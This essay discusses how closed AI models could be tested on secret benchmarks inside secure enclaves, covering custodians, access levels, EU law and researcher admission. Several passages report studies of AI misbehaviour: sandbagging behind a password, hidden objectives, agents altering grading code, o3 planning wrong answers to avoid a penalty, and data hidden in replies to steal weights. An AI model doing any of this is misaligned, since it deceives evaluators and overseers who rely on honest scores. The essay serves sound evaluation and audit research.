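Human review cannot make free text safe. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that an attacker who controls the software running a model can hide data in replies that look normal to people and simple filters. Their defence is to rerun the model on a separate, trusted machine with the same random choices and check whether it would have written the same tokens. For one model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the space for hidden data to less than 0.5%. They estimate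 that stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This would protect the weights well, but not a test set. At 0.5%, about 6 megabytes of replies could still hide 1,000 compressed questions (30 kilobytes), and a long test can produce far more text. The developer should therefore not receive the replies. A rounded score is enough for most purposes, and the test owner can describe serious problems in its own words, as AVERI did in its report to Google.

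A researcher who owns the test can work under looser rules, because the questions are not secret from them. If the model is already on sale, the custodian could let the researcher read all the replies, provided no code with access to the weights can alter them. The university group would face much stricter rules, because its results could expose both the benchmark and the model. But it has little motive to steal either, so a signed agreement and a named person responsible for the project might justify giving it more detailed results than a developer would get.

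## What researchers can learn when they cannot look

Rules that keep secrets inside an enclave also keep information from the researcher. Advice to outside testers from government institutes in nine countries and the EU suggests how much that could matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends reading the test questions where possible, comparing an automatic grader's marks with human marks on a sample, starting with small runs, keeping full records, and reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd answers. It also suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploring by hand, using 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score.

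The final run works well blind, because evaluators should not look at its questions while adjusting the test anyway. Blind submission mostly interferes with preparing for that run and checking it afterward. A test owner can still read its own questions, but the university group in the harder case cannot.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible tokens. White-box access includes the weights and the ability to train the model further.

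They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. This is close to MORF's execute-against access, with a model in place of the student records. In their comparison, de facto white-box access allows every technique that full white-box access does, except copying the weights. An enclave would not automatically provide "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

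Casper and colleagues object that black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they can easily miss rare failures and hidden triggers. These testers also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it works on any kind of model and shows how the system would actually behave. The two positions are compatible, but it remains uncertain how much more testers find when they have more access.

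### Searching for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective. This shows that an audit can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped.

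In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team of investigators increasing access to five models in stages. Two of the models were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. They did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones of sandbagging.

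The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. A custodian could offer this kind of training by letting researchers train a copy of the model and delete it afterwards.

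In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

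Tools for examining a model's internals improved results with some models and worsened them with others, and none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent might have made better use of the tools for examining internals. Still, the result suggests that a custodian could help researchers a lot just by letting them control the exact text that enters the model, which ordinary chat does not allow. The custodian could do this without showing anyone the weights.

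An automated investigator could also run inside a container, where no person needs to see the model's replies. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a similar setup on 32 small models that predict what happens to stroke patients. They planted a flaw in 24 of them and let GPT-6 Astra query each model through a calculator. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically with about 12 queries. When it could also read the weights of two neural networks, its descriptions of them hardly improved.

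But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A researcher who received such a list from an enclave would need to send in a second program to check it. Language models are also much harder to search than models with 25 inputs. And GPT-6 Astra is itself a closed model, so using it inside the enclave would require a second developer's permission.

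### Faults that a score hides

Reading transcripts can reveal problems that scores don't show, even when nobody has hidden anything. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They used a language model to search some of the transcripts. In eight cases, agents had found a test's answers online. Other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which can earn the same score of zero as doing nothing. One agent's standard instructions contained test questions. The researchers noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the agent's results.

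Their leaderboard still contained faults they had missed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked it using the published records. On an airline customer-service test, a general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below an agent built for the test. The grading program ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way, and the general agent's conversations often ended differently. The program had graded 98% of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's, and had recorded the rest as failures. Grading them all raised the general agent's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

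Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted the cost of some runs twice, listing one $74.99 run at $149.98. Both prices were plausible, and so were the airline scores, so nobody could have found either error from the published figures alone. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks.

Transcripts can also explain a surprisingly low score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of 40 hacking challenges as its main example. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the model had declined certain steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed some clear refusals because models phrase them in many ways. A custodian that releases a count of refusals therefore needs a good way to recognise them.

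Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect many more examples in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Some agents altered the grading code so that it reported success. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In their own study of an airline test, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had made the test understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed in all five of five attempts.

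### Which tests can run in a container

| Kind of test | Can a submitted container do it? | What the enclave must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, graded automatically | Yes | Scores, plus counts of refusals and ungraded answers |
| Answers graded by people | Only the part that produces the answers | Approved readers, or a grading model inside the enclave |
| Probing over several turns | Yes, if a script or an AI agent asks the questions | Saved conversations, control of the exact input and perhaps a second model |
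| Agents using tools | Yes, with simulated tools | A sealed-off computer where the agent can run code |
| Agents using the internet | Not safely on the live internet | A saved copy of the relevant websites |
| Study of internals | Yes, if the developer describes the model's structure | Reading and changing activations, and training a temporary copy |

A grading model can replace human graders if people have checked its marks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how experts write the grading rules and score some answers to calibrate the automatic grader. Experts could calibrate the grader in an enclave, using the closed model's answers to practice questions. A few approved people would still need to read a sample of the answers to the private questions.

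Expert probing is harder to automate. AISI sometimes gave experts a goal, such as "make a lot of money", and let them explore how far the model could help. Experts cannot script these conversations in advance because each question depends on the last answer. A custodian could let them question the model in a supervised room, like the Census Bureau's centres, but this would be a different service from running submitted code. An AI agent could do some of the probing instead, as in *AuditBench*.

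An agent with internet access may find the answers to a private test online, and its search terms may reveal the questions to outsiders. If the agent uses a saved copy of selected websites instead, its search terms aren't sent out, and the custodian can remove pages that contain answers. However, the test would be a weaker measure of how well the agent handles the live web.

Studying a model's internals would take the most preparation. Pour Demain's design gives researchers the necessary access, but a long list of activations is of little use on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of trial and error to turn such data into something their agent could use. If each round required a new submission and a review of the output, researchers would have the same trouble debugging as MORF's users.

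### Whether the public gets the model that was tested

Attestation can show which model ran in the enclave, but not that the public service uses the same model, filters and instructions. Inspectors of Huawei's code faced a similar gap between the code they read and the code in use. The tested model and the public one can differ without any dishonesty. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without telling customers.

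Customers can try to tell from a model's answers whether the provider has substituted a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish text written by original models from text written by compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

A company can also use the substitute for only some requests. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, the public service's answers follow the mixture

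$$P_{\text{public}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{tested}} + \pi\,P_{\text{substitute}}.$$

If a company swaps the model for a fraction $\pi$ of its requests, the difference from the tested model is $\pi$ times as large as in a complete swap, and the number of requests needed to detect it grows roughly as $1/\pi^2$. Detecting a swap on a tenth of requests would take about 100 times as many requests as detecting a complete swap. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, a statistical test could not detect a compressed model that supplied 20% of the answers.

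Complete swaps are easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to choose from a short list of options, such as letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so a different pattern of choices suggests a different model. With five such questions and 250 requests, the method detected most complete swaps among 16 models, at an estimated cost of under five cents per check. A custodian could record the tested model's choices in the enclave and compare them with those of the public service.

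A mismatch would not prove that the company had changed the weights, because different instructions or settings can also alter the choices. A similar method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time, a slight change in the randomness of answers 8% of the time, and a change in only the amount of reasoning 61% of the time. Customers would probably want to know about a change in reasoning too, since it can affect the score.

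A company that recognised these questions could send them to the tested model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation of the public service the most robust solution, but the provider has to adopt it. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier could also link public answers to the tested weights. Either way, the enclave test should include the filters and instructions that customers get. Repeating the test without them would show how much they affect the model's behaviour, which testers usually cannot find out through the public interface.

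Even the right model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. Secrecy does not prevent this, because the model has to read the questions. Dubois and colleagues mention a test whose error messages included a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. An enclave with simulated tools and no internet might give a model more clues of this kind. The network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, though sometimes it does say so. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. A researcher who received only the score could mistake this for a lack of ability in physics.

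### How much practice and staged release can recover

A custodian could reduce these losses by giving researchers a mock model and practice questions, and later releasing some of the transcripts. However, a method that works on a mock model may fail on the real one. In a trial before Taylor and colleagues' main game, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked on simple practice models, but these methods failed on the models in the main game. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on a subset of their models. On the models hardest to investigate, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

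Practice questions help researchers adapt their prompts and grading code, especially if they can run them on the real model. The AAIMES Network's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests made-up examples when the real questions are too dangerous to publish. A test owner could also release a few real questions and stop using them in the test. Neither kind of example would reveal a badly worded question among those kept private, so someone other than the owner should check the private questions before the test.

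The post also recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted institutions and developers. Developers may need detailed findings to fix their models, but they, more than anyone else, should not receive transcripts of a private test. A custodian could instead first release counts, then release categories assigned by a grading model, and finally let an approved person read some transcripts. The faults that researchers have already found give some idea of how well this would work.

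| Known fault | What would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The grader skipped half of an agent's conversations | The percentage of conversations graded |
| The leaderboard counted some costs twice | A second calculation of the total cost |
| An agent's instructions contained test questions | An automatic comparison of the two before the run |
| Refusals lowered the score | Categories assigned by a grading model and checked by people |
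| An agent used the wrong credit card | Reading transcripts, or a category for costly mistakes |
| Some tasks were faulty or ambiguous | Reading the tasks and some transcripts |

The first three checks reveal almost nothing about the questions, so a custodian could run them on every test. But researchers know to make these checks because someone once examined detailed records and found the fault. New kinds of fault will usually need a human reader too. If a fault affects a fraction $f$ of transcripts, the chance of finding at least one example in a random sample of $n$ is

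$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A reader would need to read 59 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of them, and 299 if it affects 1%. One person could read that many short answers in a few days, but agent transcripts can run to thousands of steps. In the easier case, the test owner can read the transcripts itself. For the university group, both owners would have to agree on a reader, who could describe the problems without repeating the questions.

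## Who could run such an enclave and who would be admitted

Someone would have to employ a reader whom both owners accept, guard the machine, and decide which researchers may use it. No organisation yet offers this as a permanent service for closed models. The table compares six candidates, and some of the comparison is inferred from how each one works today.

| Custodian | Who pays | Who can switch the machine off | Who can refuse a test | Who decides on publication |
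|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Both sides, by negotiation |
| A cloud company | Whoever rents the machine | The renter and the cloud company | The developer and the test owner | The developer and the test owner, by contract |
| A non-profit | Donors or users | The non-profit and its cloud host | The non-profit and the developer | The non-profit, within its agreement with the developer |
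| A national AI institute | Taxpayers | The institute or its government | The institute and the developer | The institute or its government |
| NIST | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees | NIST | NIST, and developers by not entering | NIST |
| The EU AI Office | Taxpayers | Whoever hosts the model, probably the developer | The European Commission | The Commission, which must protect business secrets |

The developer can refuse to take the test in every row but the last, because an enclave can't compel it to participate, even if it keeps the developer from reading the questions.

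### What the candidates have done so far

OpenAI's recent agreements show what a developer may allow when it hosts outside evaluators. In November 2026 it arranged "embedded" assessments with four organisations, whose staff work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

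These terms allow much more publication than AVERI's confidential report to Google did. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed with each on what they could see. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Embedded staff can study training records and how a model is used internally, which would be hard from a container. The arrangement does little to help someone keep test questions secret, because the assessors work on OpenAI's premises.

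A cloud company already has secure machines, but it has no obvious reason to judge research proposals. It would be more useful renting those machines to one of the other candidates.

AVERI has the independence a custodian needs, but not yet the money. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, and that its donors included an AI insurer and employees of leading AI companies. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, AVERI intends to help set standards for audits rather than perform them, so running a permanent facility would be a change of plan. MLCommons owns tests, so if it ran the enclave, a developer would be handing its weights to the test's owner.

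National institutes have more experience testing closed models, and the American one has begun to study enclaves. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement, signed in March, between OpenMined and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They will use PySyft to study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement could make a later facility easier to build, but the announcement mentions no service that outside researchers could use.

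The American centre has since changed its name, and its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. A foreign test owner might hesitate to send it questions, and a developer on bad terms with the administration might hesitate to work with it. NIST's separate AI Technology Evaluation is the closest thing to a public custodian, but only NIST runs the analyses.

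### What EU law requires and allows

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is the only candidate that can compel a developer to take part. According to the Commission's web page *Article 92*, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, the office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

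*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand technical access to a model's ordinary interface, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access may include everything the developer's own employees have, if appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission must specify the technical means and a deadline, and it may set a minimum speed.

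The Commission may also order a developer to turn off any logging that could record the Commission's requests, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This resembles the promise that ARC Prize asks of developers, except that a developer who disobeys the order could be fined. It has the same weakness, because the Commission may be unable to tell whether the logging is off. An enclave could provide evidence that it is, but the access rules do not mention enclaves or specify where the weights must be during a test.

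Outsiders can take part if the Commission appoints them as independent experts. It may choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether candidates share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether they have, or can use, proper security procedures. A developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

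These powers are broad, but they are for the Commission's own investigations. The university group that wants to reword a private benchmark's instructions could use them only if the Commission wanted the same study. The evaluation unit is also small, with 36 people according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office began with formal requests for information, sending the first ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

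The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers a different group, the external evaluators who work with developers. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, quotes the code's commitment to give these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The study points out that the code does not define what access is appropriate.

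The European Commission's AI Office is now working out who should qualify. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on qualifications and independence, which the office discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, asks who could grade embedded evaluators and on what grounds a developer may delay or redact their reports. The European think tank interface has recommended requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor.

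### What developers gain and what they risk

A credible score can help sell a model, as NIST's test results help sell face recognition software. A score can also help a developer show regulators and customers that it did not train on the test. Developers that expect to do well have the most reason to volunteer. If enough of them did, customers might wonder why the others had not, but this works only if customers know and care about the test.

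On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a sympathetic one. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

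In *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI and its co-authors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how much such an audit proves. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the levels as follows.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditors can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | A limited amount of non-public information |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews |
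| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| 4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information, with methods designed to detect deception |

The proposal urges leading developers to get a level 1 audit immediately and a level 2 audit within a year. Testing in an enclave would make an audit at any level more reliable, because the developer could not prepare for the questions. Such testing would not be enough for the higher levels, because it would not show how the company trains its models or uses them internally.

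A developer has to weigh these benefits against the risks of a bad score and of losing secrets. Hurel and colleagues examined the risk of losing secrets in three workshops in late 2025, and consulted 39 experts in all. They rated different kinds of access against seven security risks, including theft of the model and stolen passwords. Permission to change a model's internals ranked as the most dangerous, and ordinary queries and the developer's own evaluation results ranked among the least. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and Google paid for the project.

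The study recommends enclaves as a defence against theft and accidental exposure. An enclave that deletes everything and shuts down after a test would also help with another of the seven risks, access that continues after a project ends. But the seven don't specifically include the risk that the developer learns the test questions. The study's suggested contract terms also mostly protect developers. They would require evaluators to destroy data, avoid collecting outputs for distillation, and report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. A test owner would have to negotiate protection separately.

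### Why a test owner might prefer a contract

Many test owners may decide that a promise not to store the questions is good enough, especially if they can replace leaked questions with little effort. They see every reply through the ordinary interface and avoid the code review that an enclave requires.

Under a contract, the owner can act on a breach only after discovering it, and a developer that secretly trained on the questions would leave little evidence except a surprisingly good score. Enclaves therefore make more sense for questions that are hazardous or expensive to replace. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also suggests a commercial reason. Audit firms that could keep their prompts secret could treat them as intellectual property and reuse them across clients.

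### Will access stay limited to a few approved bodies?

A developer is likely to admit only a few established organisations. Each new outsider requires legal work and staff time and adds some risk of a leak, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Once a few respected organisations have tested a model, one more adds little to its credibility. OpenAI's pilot fits this pattern. Its four partners, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are all specialist organisations rather than individual academics. Apollo and METR had already worked with OpenAI, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

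A small group of regular partners also has a reason to hold back criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an evaluator may soften its findings to get invited to the next evaluation, and that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot remove that pressure. Official scoring of evaluators could shrink the group further if it rewards past access to closed models, since newcomers have none.

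The main reply is that admitting each new outsider takes so much work because every agreement is different. Hurel and colleagues found that decisions about access are still "ad hoc" and that even the words for different levels of access vary. With standard terms, a reviewed template and a shared enclave, a developer could do most of the work once. Beers and Toner describe a small success of this kind at Dailymotion, a French video platform. In 2023 outside researchers used mock data to write code that tested whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion. Because they never saw the real data, the project did not need an extensive legal review.

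However, Dailymotion had approved the question, and in every OpenMined project until then, the company could reject any question it disliked. MORF is another reason for caution, because free software was not enough to spread it. Standard tools would probably bring in more test owners with ordinary question-and-answer tests, because the developer reveals little more than it does to a paying customer. They would help less with studying a model's internals or asking embarrassing questions. For those projects, Beers and Toner recommend laws that require companies to cooperate with important research.

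### What an independent academic would need

MORF was intended for university researchers who had a research question but no security team. None of the current arrangements reliably gives such a researcher access. OpenAI selects the organisations that carry out its embedded assessments, the Commission appoints experts for its own evaluations, and NIST expects participants in its programme to bring their own data. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies not to treat embedded evaluators as a replacement for broader access for independent researchers.

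The most important admission rule would be that the developer does not decide who is admitted. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposed a similar rule for social media. The National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and the companies would have to provide the data. A custodian for AI models could give the developer a few weeks to raise specific objections, as the EU does with its experts, and then decide for itself.

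The checks on researchers should depend on what they will see. For a job that returns only rounded scores, a confirmed identity, a signed agreement and ethics approval would probably be enough, as they were for MORF. Someone who wants to read transcripts or record activations might need a background check like those at the Census centres. Researchers could rely on the custodian's security instead of their university's. EU law already allows something like this, because the Commission can consider security procedures that an expert has access to as well as those the expert owns.

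The university group would also need the benchmark owner's permission, which the EU's powers over AI developers do not provide. When it accepts a benchmark, a custodian could ask the owner to agree to certain follow-up studies, such as ones that reword the instructions or report scores by topic. Otherwise each academic would have to negotiate with an owner who has little to gain.

Legal protection matters more to an individual than to a government institute. Beers and Toner call for a "safe harbour", which would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would also need a right to publish unfavourable results. The AI Evaluator Forum would let companies request only temporary redactions, for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property. The same rule would be sensible here, with the custodian rather than the developer judging whether a redaction is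 justified.

Funding would have to cover people as well as machines, because review and support take much longer than the test itself. Many academics could not afford a fee like OpenSAFELY's without a grant. If developers paid for individual projects, they could favour friendly researchers, so a fixed annual payment into a common fund would be safer. Public research agencies could also contribute, and the custodian could use part of the money to pay early users, as Baker and Hutt suggest.
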